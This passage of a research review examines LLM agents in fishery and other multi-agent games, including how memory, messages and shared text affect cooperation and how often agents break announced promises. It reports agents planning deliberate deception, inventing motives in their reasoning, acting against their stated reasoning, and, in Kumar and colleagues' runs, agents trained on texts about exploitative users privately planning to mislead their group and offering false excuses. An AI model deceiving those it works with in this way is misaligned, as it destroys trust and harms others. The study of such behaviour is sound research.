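Suppose the five agents meet on 30 January and agree to a limit of 10 tons each. John's memory then gains a line recording that limit, along with the model's own note on the conversation. In an example from Piatti and colleagues, the note is about a conservation fund Jack had proposed.

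The harvest prompt on 1 February includes these memories but not the transcript. The prompt therefore gives the group's limit without the argument behind it, alongside another memory that gives the current stock. If the stock has fallen since the group chose its limit, the model has to infer that the limit no longer fits the stock.

The reflection step adds memories that omit the catch limit. Faulkner and colleagues print some of a leader's memories from the sixth month of an AgentElect run. One is a 5-ton limit from the end of April. Two more, dated a day later, are general conclusions that the group uses adaptive quotas and puts long-term management ahead of short-term gain. AgentElect's software also selects only ten memories for each prompt, based on how recent they are and on the phase of the game, so a limit that the group stops renewing could be missing from later prompts.

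A model may not act on the number even when it is in its memory. GovSim's hint about the sustainable catch tests this, because Piatti and colleagues put it in the same list of memories. With the hint, Llama-3-70B groups went from collapsing in the first month to lasting all twelve in the fishery and on the river, but they still ruined the pasture in the first month. Claude 3 Haiku groups with the hint lasted twelve months in the fishery but only 2.2 on the river. One line of memory can greatly change a model's harvest in one scenario, but the same model may not use it in another with the same arithmetic.

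The hint gives a fact about the lake, while the quota line adds that the others have accepted a limit. An experimenter could test whether this addition matters by giving one line or the other to agents that have never talked. If "the community agreed on 10 tons" worked no better than "the lake can spare 10 tons each", the mention of an agreement would add little beyond the number.

### What the models could do alone

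Piatti and colleagues also tested each model outside the game, with 150 questions for each of four skills. The table shows how closely scores on each skill tracked survival time across the models. An R² of 1 would mean that the scores predicted survival time perfectly.

| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock if everyone catches a given amount | 0.69 |
| Choose a catch, with no group to talk to | 0.92 |
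| Find the largest sustainable catch, assuming that everyone catches the same | 0.76 |
| Find the largest sustainable catch, with no such assumption in the question | 0.82 |

Scores on the second test were low, at most about 30% when averaged over the fishery, the pasture and the river. Piatti and colleagues take this as further evidence that models need to communicate to arrive at sustainable norms, but the results differed widely between the three scenarios. One version of GPT-4 scored 66% in the fishery, while no model exceeded 27% in the pasture or 20% on the river. Llama-2-13B had the best score on the river, even though its groups ruined the river in the first month of every run.

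The test also predicts behavior in the game poorly. In the river scenario, GPT-4o chose sustainably only 9% of the time on the test, yet its groups lasted 9.2 months on average in the game, and they had to get through the first month without talking. The test questions used stocks from 10 to 100 units, whereas the game starts with a full resource, so GPT-4o may have done much better when the river was clean.

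GPT-4o's fishery results give a rough idea of how much talk adds. The model chose a sustainable catch 53% of the time in the test, 68% in silent groups and about 99% in groups that talked. The silent agents had memories of earlier months, and the test supplied none, so talk explains at most the rise from 68% to 99%.

Piatti and colleagues describe the fourth test as one of forming beliefs about other agents, and they stress its correlation with survival. It uses the same question as the third test, without the instruction to assume equal catches. The prompt gives the model no information about the other agents, and only the equal-share answer counts as correct, so the test measures whether a model assumes equal shares without being told to. That assumption is useful in a group, and a conversation can lead models to adopt it if they don't make it on their own. But more capable models tend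 to do better on most tests of this kind, so the correlation is weak evidence that insight into other agents prevents the fish stock from collapsing.

### One sentence before each choice

GovSim's results don't show which part of a conversation changes a model's choice. Lorè and colleagues looked at this more closely in their ten-round games, in which pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) exchanged a sentence before choosing between two actions, A and B. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, both players get nothing if both choose B.

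The prompts presented each game in one of six framings, as an abstract interaction, business competition, environmental policy, a friendship, teamwork or diplomacy. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs of agents for every combination of model, game and framing, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs. In the runs with messages, neither agent saw the other's sentence until both had written theirs.

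The main measure was how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next:

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |
| Average | 63.8% | 18.9% |

Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents switched at every opportunity. They were following a pattern, since an agent that tossed a coin each round would switch only half the time. These two models account for about 87% of the overall drop in switching. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, messages made choices clearly steadier in 71 and clearly less steady in five, all of which involved Falcon or Gemma in the friendship or teamwork framings.

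The agents also cooperated more. In all four games, the players' combined payoff is highest, or tied for highest, when both choose A. Messages raised the frequency of both choosing A by 26 to 30 percentage points, including from 42% to 72% in the prisoner's dilemma. However, Lorè and colleagues always labelled the cooperative action A and listed it first in the prompt, so part of the increase may have come from messages making the models more inclined to answer "A".

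### Real, swapped and irrelevant messages

To find out what it was about the messages that mattered, Lorè and colleagues took 38,400 decisions from the games with messages and put each one to the model again, changing only the latest message. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers A in one round and $q$ is the probability in the next, the chance that it switches is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = (p-q)^2 + p(1-p) + q(1-q)$$

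The first term on the right is large when the model's probability of answering A changes a lot between rounds, and the other two are large when that probability is near 50%. If the model answers A with 90% probability in both rounds, the chance of a switch is 18%, all of it from the last two terms. If the probability falls from 90% to 10%, the chance of a switch is 82%, and 64 points of that come from the first term.

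The next table shows how much each kind of text reduced the chance of switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting the latest message. A negative number means more switching. The irrelevant text consisted of sentences like "The sky is blue."

| Latest text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | -0.4 | -0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | -0.2 | 0.3 |
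| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | -0.5 | -2.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | -0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, presented as the partner's | -8.2 | -0.5 | -6.4 | -10.9 |

For Qwen, irrelevant text had more than half the effect of a real message. It mostly made the model's choice more decisive within each round, whereas real messages also kept its leaning from changing between rounds. Qwen's own sentence worked about as well as the partner's, as long as the prompt attributed it to the partner. But irrelevant text attributed to the partner increased switching in all four models, so a partner's message has to make some sense in the game to help.

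For Falcon, irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message. For Gemma and Granite, the latest message made almost no difference. This is surprising for Granite, whose switching fell by 73.5 points over whole games. The benefit probably built up through earlier messages and choices, which the replay left in place.

Another replay varied the partner's last action as well as its message. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a selfish message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch when the partner had just played A, and 24 points less likely when the partner had just played B. If GovSim agents respond to messages in a similar way, the effect of a promise will depend on whether the agent making it has just overfished or kept to the limit.

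### Removing a direction inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. Lorè and colleagues averaged these numbers over prompts with a message about mutual benefit, did the same for selfish messages, and took the difference. The result is a direction, $d$, that separates the two kinds of message. They then had Qwen and Falcon play the prisoner's dilemma again. Whenever the model chose an action, they removed the part of its internal state $h$ that lay along this direction:

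$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

The intervention, applied to one layer at a time, did not clearly increase switching up to layer 18 of 28. It raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70% at layer 22 and Falcon's by 58 points at layer 20. Qwen still strongly favored one action each round and then changed to the other, rather than choosing at random, much as it had without messages.

So the models' steadiness depends on something in these late layers, but it may not be the content of the messages. The two kinds of message also favour different actions, so the direction could represent the coming choice between A and B instead. Lorè and colleagues did not repeat the games with a random direction removed, which would have shown whether any similar damage has the same effect.

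### From two players to five

If GovSim's models respond to extra text as Qwen and Falcon did, part of the harm from silencing the agents in the ablation may come from their catches becoming less steady. If all five agents alternate between catching 15 tons and 5, they average the sustainable 10 tons each but empty a full lake in the third month. Steady catches help only at the right level, though, since a constant 15 tons each is even worse.

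The effect is probably smaller in GovSim. Without messages, a two-player agent saw the game's progress mostly as letters and scores, and Qwen and Granite may have alternated out of a tendency not to repeat their last answer. A GovSim agent without messages still has written memories, and it reasons step by step before it names a catch.

The experiment also can't show how quotas work. Lorè and colleagues told the agents not to reveal their choice of action in their messages, so no agent could openly promise to take, say, 10 tons. There was no stock to deplete, and each agent had only one partner. In a group of five, an agent would have to decide which of the four others to believe, and whether enough of them would hold back to make its own restraint worthwhile.

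### When shared text makes agents conform

Text that all the agents read can make them act alike, for better or worse. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a list of relationships to the prompts in GovSim but left the harvests and discussions unchanged. The list might rate John's attitude towards Kate as 1, the friendliest value, and towards Jack as -1, the most hostile. Other versions rated how much the agents trusted each other, or how far they followed each other's proposals.

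Shen and colleagues combined GovSim's measures into one score out of 100. They compared groups of three agents with all-friendly relationships to groups with all-hostile ones, using four models and three kinds of relationship. The friendly groups scored clearly higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, and for GPT-4.1 the gap was about 81 points.

Much of that gap may come from hostile relationships lowering the score. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly relationships as with no list of relationships. Llama-3.3-70B gained up to 41 points, and the other two models gained in some versions and lost in others. Even a list describing every relationship as neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. Some of this effect doesn't depend on conversation, since in the example runs from Shen and colleagues, friendly and mixed groups already differed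 in the first month, before anyone had spoken.

In the fishery, acting alike is mostly useful because these models can usually find a sustainable catch. Shen and colleagues also tested groups on exam questions, where agents can agree on a wrong answer. Three agents answered separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing the others'. In one group of open-weight models, changing the influence ratings from hostile to friendly raised agreement from 33.8% to 76.9% of the questions on which the agents had first disagreed. Unanimous right answers rose from 23% to 45% of those questions, but unanimous wrong answers also rose, from 11% to 32%.

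A friendly group might settle on a bad quota in the same way, particularly if the fish grow back unpredictably and nobody can check the number. So an experiment on whether friendlier talk helps should record both whether the group agreed on a quota and whether that quota was sustainable.

### When a long record does harm

An agent can remember other agents' past overfishing as well as quotas. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games with two or three players for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. The record contained only past decisions, and the agents knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another.

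In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see 80 rounds than when they could see two. The drops ranged from 3 to 85 percentage points. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 90% or higher.

The content of the record of past rounds mattered more than its length. In one game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. In the ordinary games, a single defection could stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds, giving the agents a reason to retaliate and so add more defections to the record.

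Writing out their reasoning often made the models less forgiving. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. This could matter in GovSim, where the harvest prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

The kind of reasoning may also matter. The models that kept cooperating wrote more about long-term consequences. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on such reasoning from one game, its cooperation with 80 rounds in view rose in all four games, in one of them from 34.8% to 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned more about cooperating than about thinking ahead.

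GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92% when it could see two past rounds to 23% when it could see ten. A twelve-month GovSim run could also be long enough for a bad record to build up.

A conversation could counter this by giving the agents a rule for sharing. If they renewed the rule each month, a recent quota would stay near the top of their memories. The conversation could also fill their memories with complaints about whoever broke the previous quota. Deleting the quotas before the next harvest in some runs, and the complaints in others, would show which affects the catch more.

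## Do the agents keep their agreements?

Language-model agents often don't do what they announced, at least in small games where their instructions tell them to earn as much as they can. How often depends on the model and the game. In one experiment, agents running on Llama-4-Maverick broke about 10% of their promises about fishing and 98% of those about what they would order in a restaurant. Some broken promises hurt the other agents, but many hurt nobody, and a few rescued the group.

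Most of the evidence comes from two studies led by Jerick Shi. The experimenters wrote the promises in the first study, and the agents wrote their own in the second.

### Promises the models did not make

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues gave nine models six one-round games, for groups of three, four and five. Each prompt explained the rules, told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. The model had made no announcement, and there were no other players. Shi and colleagues tested every combination of announcements, so a model might read that it had promised to catch no fish, or as many as the rules allowed. Each model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its decision.

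The average of 56.6% broken announcements covers a wide range, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

A model that ignored its own announcement would still sometimes match it by chance. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and every possible announcement comes up equally often, so such a model would match its announcement half the time in the two-action games and one time in six in the six-action games. Averaged over the six games, it would break 66.7% of its announcements, which is exactly what GPT-5-mini did at all three group sizes. The average model kept 43.4% of its announcements, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance, so it gave them some weight, but not much.

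The prompts gave the models little reason to keep their agreements. The stated goal was to "maximize your final payout", and with only one round, the other agents had no chance to respond to a broken agreement. A model that breaks its word whenever doing so raises its payout is following those instructions.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This is doubtful, because a person who reads that they made a promise they never made may not feel bound by it. The experiment shows how models treat a line of text about a promise when the prompt asks for the highest payoff, which may differ from how they treat a quota they have just argued for.

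### A lake that collapses above 15 fish

One of the six games is a commons dilemma. Each agent catches between 0 and 5 fish. With five agents, the lake collapses if they catch more than 15 in total, and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each agent keeps its catch. The game has only one round, so fish left in the lake are worth nothing.

Suppose all five agents promise to take 3 fish each, for a total of 15. If Kate takes 4, the total is 16 and everyone gets nothing, including her. If she takes 2, she has one fish fewer. She can't do better than 3, so her gain from breaking the promise, $\Gamma$, is $3 - 3 = 0$, and the agreement is self-enforcing.

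The same goes for any set of promises that adds up to exactly 15, including very unfair ones. If Kate promises 0 and the others promise 4, 4, 4 and 3, she can't gain by catching a fish, because one more would collapse the fish stock.

Suppose instead that they all promise 2. The others will take 8 between them, so Kate can take 5 and the total is only 13. Her $\Gamma$ is $5 - 2 = 3$, and the others still get their 2 fish each. This margin gives each member a reason to break its word, but it also protects against mistakes, since in the 3-fish agreement one agent who miscounts ruins everybody.

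The lake can collapse if more than one agent notices the spare fish. If Kate and Luke both take 5 and the others take 2, the total is 16, which is enough to collapse it. Five copies of the same model are quite likely to notice the spare fish at the same time. The one-round experiment could not show this happening, because each model decided alone and Shi and colleagues judged each breach as if every other agent had kept the agreement.

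### Who gains from a broken promise?

Shi and colleagues sort breaches into four classes, according to whether the agent earns more than it would have by keeping its word and whether the group does worse.

| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
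| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

Each percentage covers only the situations where at least one breach of that class was possible, so the column doesn't add up to 100%. The models were about twice as likely to take a profitable breach that left the group no worse off as one that harmed it. However, the two kinds mostly arise in different games, so this doesn't show that the models chose between them out of concern for the group.

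In the fishing game, Shi and colleagues measure the group's welfare only by whether the lake survives. Here is how some of Kate's possible breaches come out:

| Announcements | What Kate does | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 each | Takes 4 | 16 fish: everyone gets nothing | Sabotaging |
| 2 each | Takes 5 | 13 fish: Kate gets 5, the others 2 each | Win-win |
| 2 each | Takes 1 | 9 fish: Kate gets 1, the others 2 each | Sabotaging |
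| Kate 5, the others 3 each | Takes 3 | 15 fish instead of 17: everyone gets 3 instead of nothing | Win-win |
| Kate 5, the others 15 between them | Takes 0 | 15 fish instead of 20: Kate gets nothing, the others keep their catch | Altruistic |
| 4 each | Takes 1 | 17 fish: the lake collapses anyway | Sabotaging |

In the fourth and fifth rows, keeping the promise would have destroyed the lake. In the third, Kate broke her promise only by taking less than she said she would.

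A selfish breach is impossible in this game. To come out ahead, Kate has to end up with some fish, which means the lake has survived, and survival is all that the welfare measure records. (The published results list a few selfish breaches in groups of four, which the definitions should rule out.)

With five agents, the nine models broke an average of 69% of their announcements about fishing. Win-win breaches made up about 36 of those 69 percentage points, sabotaging breaches 27 and altruistic breaches 6. In the altruistic breaches, a model took less than it had announced and the lake survived as a result.

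The sabotage rate overstates the harm models do by changing their plans. When the others have announced more than 15 fish between them, the lake collapses whatever the model does, yet any change of plan counts as sabotage. These cases are common enough that a model which ignored its own announcement would get a sabotage rate of about 20% from them alone, and GPT-5-mini's rate was 21%. A worked example in the paper leaves out changes that make no difference, but the published rates seem to include them, since the four classes add up to the total. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of 53% is too high to explain this way. The model may have overfished or taken too little from a safe lake, and the sabotage label covers both.

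"Win-win" can be too generous a label when the same lake will be fished again. In GovSim, any extra ton Kate took would later leave fewer fish for her and the others to catch, unless the group had left more fish than the lake needs to refill.

### Do the models mention that they are breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches and rate how aware of the promise the model seemed, from 1 to 5. A 1 means the reasoning never mentions the announcement. A 3 means it acknowledges the change neutrally, for example as reconsidering. A 5 means it treats the announcement strategically, for example by pointing out that nobody can observe the choice.

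The paper concludes that most promise-breaking happens without any stated awareness of it, but its counts support a weaker claim. Of the 20,428 breaches, 10,132, or just under half, scored 1. Adding the breaches in which the agent mentioned the announcement but not the change brings the share to 54%.

Much of this comes from two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which left out the announcement in more than 80% of their breaches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out in 26% and Qwen3-235B in 19%. Six of the nine models mentioned the announcement in most of their breaches.

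If a model's reasoning doesn't mention that it is breaking its announcement, that is weak evidence that it didn't notice, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. When a model does explain itself, the explanation may be wrong. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 5 fish after an announcement of 0 and wrote that it had announced 0 to encourage the others to catch more. The experimenters had picked that number, so the model invented a motive for a choice it hadn't made. In another, Qwen3-30B's reasoning ends by recommending that it keep its promise and take 0 fish, but the recorded catch is 5.

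### Promises the agents wrote themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds. Most of their groups mixed models, but they also tested groups of five agents running on a single model (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick). They ran each of these groups 20 times per game.

In each round, each agent first writes a private plan. The agents then take turns announcing what they will do, and each can read the earlier announcements. Each agent then privately chooses an action. Afterwards, all the agents learn what the others said and did, and each writes a short assessment of every other agent with a trust score from 1 to 5. The software puts these assessments in the next round's planning prompt.

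The fishing game keeps its limit of 15 fish. The lake resets each round, so if it collapses, the agents lose only that round's catch.

| Model | Promises broken, first round → last | Average over ten rounds | Average fish earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 71% | 74.2% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% → 41% | 53.8% | 1.15 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31% → 7% | about 10% | 2.05 |

An equal split of 15 fish would have given every agent 3 per round, so none of the groups did very well.

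Llama's results are the best sign in either study that a model kept promises it could have profited from breaking. No Llama agent earned less than one fish in a round, so the lake never collapsed. The agents caught about 2 fish each and kept about 90% of their promises, so they must usually have promised about 2. As in the example above, any one of them could have taken 5 without making the lake collapse.

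But the agents might have taken the same amount without a promise. An agent that has already decided to take 2 fish will announce 2 and take 2. Shi and colleagues didn't run the game without announcements, so their results don't show whether the Llama agents would have taken more if they had promised nothing.

The Claude agents earned nothing in the first round of any run, presumably because every group took more than 15 fish. After that they broke fewer promises, and their average earnings rose to 1.86 fish in the sixth round before falling to 1.34 in the last. No agent in these groups of five Claude copies ever earned more than 3 fish in a round, an equal share of the safe catch, even by breaking a promise.

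Agents can break fewer promises without starting to cooperate. In the public goods game, each agent gets 5 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool, which the software multiplies by 1.5 and shares out equally. Between the first round and the last, the share of promises broken fell from 97% to 5% for GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 8% for Claude. Claude's earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07 tokens per round, so its agents had begun to contribute. GPT-5.2's agents finished on 5.03, almost exactly what they would get if nobody contributed, so the promises they kept were to give almost nothing.

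Agents can also help the group by breaking their announcements. In the restaurant game, diners split the bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. If everyone orders cheap, each diner's payoff is 3, and if everyone orders expensive, it is 2. A single diner who orders expensive among four who order cheap gets 6.80 and leaves the others with 1.80 each. Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but they all ended up ordering the expensive dish and got exactly 2.

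No model was honest or dishonest in every game. Claude broke 62% of its promises in a game where somebody has to volunteer, and none in a game where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes. In the second game, every agent announced full effort and then made it. The theory of cheap talk predicts that promises will hold there, because an agent that believes the others will make full effort does best by doing the same.

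### Was the breach planned?

Shi and colleagues use the agents' private plans to check whether an agent already meant to break its promise when it made it. They call a breach premeditated if the agent's announcement differed from its plan. In the fishing game, 89% of Claude's breaches were premeditated, compared with 54% of GPT-5.2's and 28% of Llama's. In the games where models broke the most promises, over 90% of breaches were premeditated.

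In 9% of cases in the fishing game, a Claude agent set out to deceive by announcing something other than what it planned to do, but then did what it had announced.

The plans are imperfect evidence of intent, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. The model writes each plan in response to a prompt with separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say in public, which suggests to the model that the two might differ. The software also shows the agent its plan again when it makes its announcement and when it acts, so a plan to deceive might cause the breach rather than reveal an existing intention.

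The measure can also count a change of mind as deceit. Suppose Kate plans to take 3 fish and speaks last. The other four have announced 13 between them, so she announces 2. She then worries that someone will take more than they announced, so she takes 1 to be safe. Her announcement differed from both her plan and her catch, so the published formula counts this as premeditated deception. According to the paper's text, a catch that matches neither the plan nor the announcement shouldn't count. The two definitions agree when a game has only two actions, but they can differ in the fishing game.

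So a high premeditation rate is more convincing in a game like the restaurant one, which has only two dishes. If an agent plans to order one dish, announces the other, and then doesn't order the dish it announced, it must have ordered the one it planned to.

### When agents read announcements differently

Groups that mix models have a further problem if the models treat announcements differently. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats them as commitments to coordinate around, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their main evidence is the restaurant game, in which one Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agent averaged 0.82 and the others 2.37. Both gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten.

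The figures don't fit this explanation very well. These payoffs are what the group would get if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time when playing with Claude agents and a third of the time with GPT-5.2 agents. The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have said they would order the expensive dish. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of theirs. If Llama's mistake had been to trust false promises, it should have lost more among the GPT-5.2 agents, but it lost more among the Claude agents.

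Llama also broke nearly all its own announcements when the other diners were copies of itself, which would be odd if it interpreted announcements as binding. The models plainly behave differently, and one model can consistently lose in a mixed group, but it is less clear whether they interpret announcements differently.

Shi and colleagues describe this exploitation as strongest in the restaurant game, although their results show a larger gap in payoffs in another game, where going to a bar pays 10 if fewer than half the agents go. One Claude agent among four Llama agents averaged up to 8.55 there, while the Llama agents got almost nothing. But Llama agents nearly always stay at home in this game and get nothing in groups of their own too, so the Claude agent did not gain at their expense, and the restaurant game remains the better example of exploitation.

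In the fishing game, the gap was largest when one GPT-5.2 agent announced last among four Llama agents. It averaged 3.83 fish, while the Llama agents averaged 1.98, almost as much as they earned on their own (2.05). The GPT-5.2 agent was therefore mostly taking fish they had left unclaimed, as Kate does when she takes 5 after everyone promises 2.

A lone Llama agent lost more by showing restraint. When it announced first among four Claude agents, it averaged 1.43 fish, while the Claude agents averaged 2.10. Claude agents averaged 1.15 in all-Claude groups.

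### Promises made in free conversation

Agents seem to keep more of their promises when they choose whether to make them. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested six models in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. In most versions, agents could send the group a free-form message before each decision. A classifier picked out the promises, and a promise counted as broken if the contribution missed the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or by more than 25%.

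Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises across all the experiments. The other five models broke far fewer, although they too could have gained by breaking them. Each agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for every token it contributes, so keeping a promise to contribute 15 tokens leaves it 10.2 tokens worse off than contributing nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely broke its own promises in Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, but it broke 48% of the announcements that Shi and colleagues assigned to it in a similar public goods game with five players. This is what one would expect if models treat their own words as more binding, or at least tend to continue what they have already written.

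Other differences could also explain it. In the longer game, a broken promise could hurt an agent in later rounds, and many of the groups had a manager who could punish them. Qwen broke more of its promises in groups without a manager, 20% when agents could send both public and private messages and 34% when they could send only public ones. The tolerance of 5 tokens or 25% also excludes small breaches that Shi and colleagues would have counted. And agents who choose their own messages can avoid promising what they don't intend to do, whereas an assigned announcement may commit them to something absurd.

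The classifier is another source of error because it turned vague statements into numbers. It could record a general statement of support for cooperation as a promise of 17.5 tokens.

### Do agents keep a quota they negotiated?

A brief search found no study that reports how often agents keep a harvest quota they agreed on in open discussion. The Indiana experiments reported this for people, as the share of decisions that broke the agreement, but GovSim research has focused on whether the resource survives.

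Over-usage is a poor measure of whether agents keep their agreements, because it compares a catch with the sustainable amount rather than the agreed quota. If the quota is 8 tons and Kate takes 10 from a full lake, she has broken the agreement without overusing the lake. If the quota is 15 tons and she takes 15, she has kept the agreement but overused the lake.

The rate of overfishing puts a rough limit on how often agents seriously breached their agreements. In the original GovSim fishery, GPT-4o agents that could talk overfished in only about 1% of harvests, so they can't often have exceeded a 10-ton quota. They could have exceeded a lower quota much more often without anyone noticing.

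Individual conversations are little more than anecdotes. In the mixed group that Curvo and colleagues describe, John asked Luke, the GPT-4o-mini agent, why he had taken 20 tons in the first month. Luke replied that he had thought this was a good balance between a large catch and leaving enough for everyone. He cut his catch after the group agreed on 10 tons each, but his explanation suggests that he had misjudged the limit. If so, he may have cut it more because he had learned the right number than because of the agreement.

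Two simulations with formal rules don't show whether agents keep their agreements either. In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, agents judge in words whether someone has violated the policy they voted for, so there is no fixed limit to compare with each catch. In Rehm's simulation, agents can enact catch limits as computer code, which the software applies, so a catch within the limit doesn't show that an agent chose to comply.

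Researchers could measure compliance from GovSim's existing records by comparing each catch with the limit saved in the agents' memories. They should count catches above and below the quota separately, since an agent that takes less than its quota hasn't broken the agreement. They should also note which agents accepted the quota, because some never speak in the discussion.

Even when compliance is high, showing that an agreement changed the catch requires a comparison with silent groups that face the same stock. If agents with a 10-ton quota take 10 tons, and agents that have never talked also take 10 tons, the agreement has not changed the catch.

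## Do public reproach and penalties hold agents to an agreement?

In one run of GovSim's fishery, an agent named Luke caught 24 tons the month after its group had agreed on a limit of 15. John complained. Luke replied that the catch was "a miscalculation on my part, not a rejection of our agreement", and promised to stay within the limit. Kate and Jack praised Luke's honesty, and the group reaffirmed the 15-ton limit. The lake was already empty, so Luke's new promise was never tested.

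The run comes from Kumar and colleagues, who had trained the model behind Luke on documents that portray AI users as exploitative. The other four agents ran on the ordinary Qwen3-32B. Before the harvest, Luke called the agreement "a tool for manipulation, not a binding contract" in its private reasoning and settled on 25 tons, one ton more than the lake could supply. When Luke wrote its excuse, its prompt still contained the 15-ton limit and a record that it had wanted 25 tons, so the excuse did not come from a gap in its memory.

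The agreement would have emptied the lake even if Luke had kept its word. Luke had taken 25 tons in the first month, and when John and Kate objected, it suggested a new limit of 15 tons each. John, Jack and Emma accepted. The lake would start the next month with 70 tons, so the sustainable share was 7 tons each, while five catches of 15 tons would total 75. When the group later discussed Luke's breach, Emma, the most careful member, said that taking only 4 tons in the second month might have sent the wrong message, and promised to take 15.

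### Apologies without restraint

Kumar and colleagues picked that run as a clear illustration, so it can't show how common such episodes are. In another run, Luke took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to a 10-ton limit when the others challenged it. It then took 12 tons in each of the next two months, after reasoning privately that the others would dismiss such a small excess as an oversight. Both times it told them it hadn't meant to overfish and promised to do better. In the fourth month it took 15 of the remaining 30 tons, and the lake collapsed. The complaints may have helped to bring Luke's catch down from 30 tons to 12, but not to the limit.

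Kumar and colleagues ran 15 groups with an agent like Luke and 15 in which the fifth agent had instead learned from texts about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Measure | Trained on texts about exploitative users | Trained on texts about misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| First catch above 10 tons | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Later request above the agent's own latest promise | 32 of 39 | 7 of 53 |
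| Remarks that were mainly excuses | 47 of 126 | 25 of 166 |
| Groups that lasted 12 months | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Both kinds of agent usually started by overfishing, but the second kind mostly kept the promises it made afterwards. Criticism may work better on agents that keep their promises. Even so, two thirds of its groups failed, perhaps because they had also agreed on limits that were too high.

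Kumar and colleagues never put the same agents in a group that couldn't talk, so we can't tell from these counts how much the reproach achieved. But the counts do suggest that an apology is a poor sign of what an agent will do next. In the months for which the experimenters could check private reasoning, the agents trained on exploitative users explained away a high catch 36 times. Each time, their reasoning contained a plan to mislead the others or gain at their expense.

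In the 24-ton conversation, the agents repeatedly urge one another to be accountable, but nobody proposes a consequence for Luke. After a group made up entirely of exploitative agents had just emptied its lake, one of them did argue that a limit agreed in a chat would need a penalty, since someone would always cheat.

### A newcomer that cut its catch

Talk sometimes seems to restrain a selfish agent. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. The newcomer hadn't seen the earlier months. In one run, it took a large catch in month 4 and smaller ones afterwards. Piatti and colleagues attribute the reduction to its discussions with the other four.

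Over all the runs, the newcomer made outcomes worse. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, average survival time fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 units to 35. The fall in catch is more convincing evidence than the fall in the survival rate, which amounts to 5 surviving runs out of 15 instead of 8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost half the time.

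The run in which the newcomer cut back is also hard to interpret. An agent that arrives in month 4 doesn't know what limit the others have settled on, and it learns the limit in the same conversation in which they criticize its catch. The GPT-4o-mini agent that cut its catch in a group of DeepSeek agents was in much the same position. An experimenter could separate the effect of criticism from that of learning the limit by telling some newcomers the limit without criticizing them, and criticizing others without telling them the limit.

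It may also matter that the newcomer only wanted profit. An agent with that goal loses money if the lake collapses, so the others can persuade it that restraint is profitable. In the 24-ton run, Luke reasoned about gaining an advantage over the others, so an argument about the health of the lake gave it little reason to stop.

### When a bad reputation costs something

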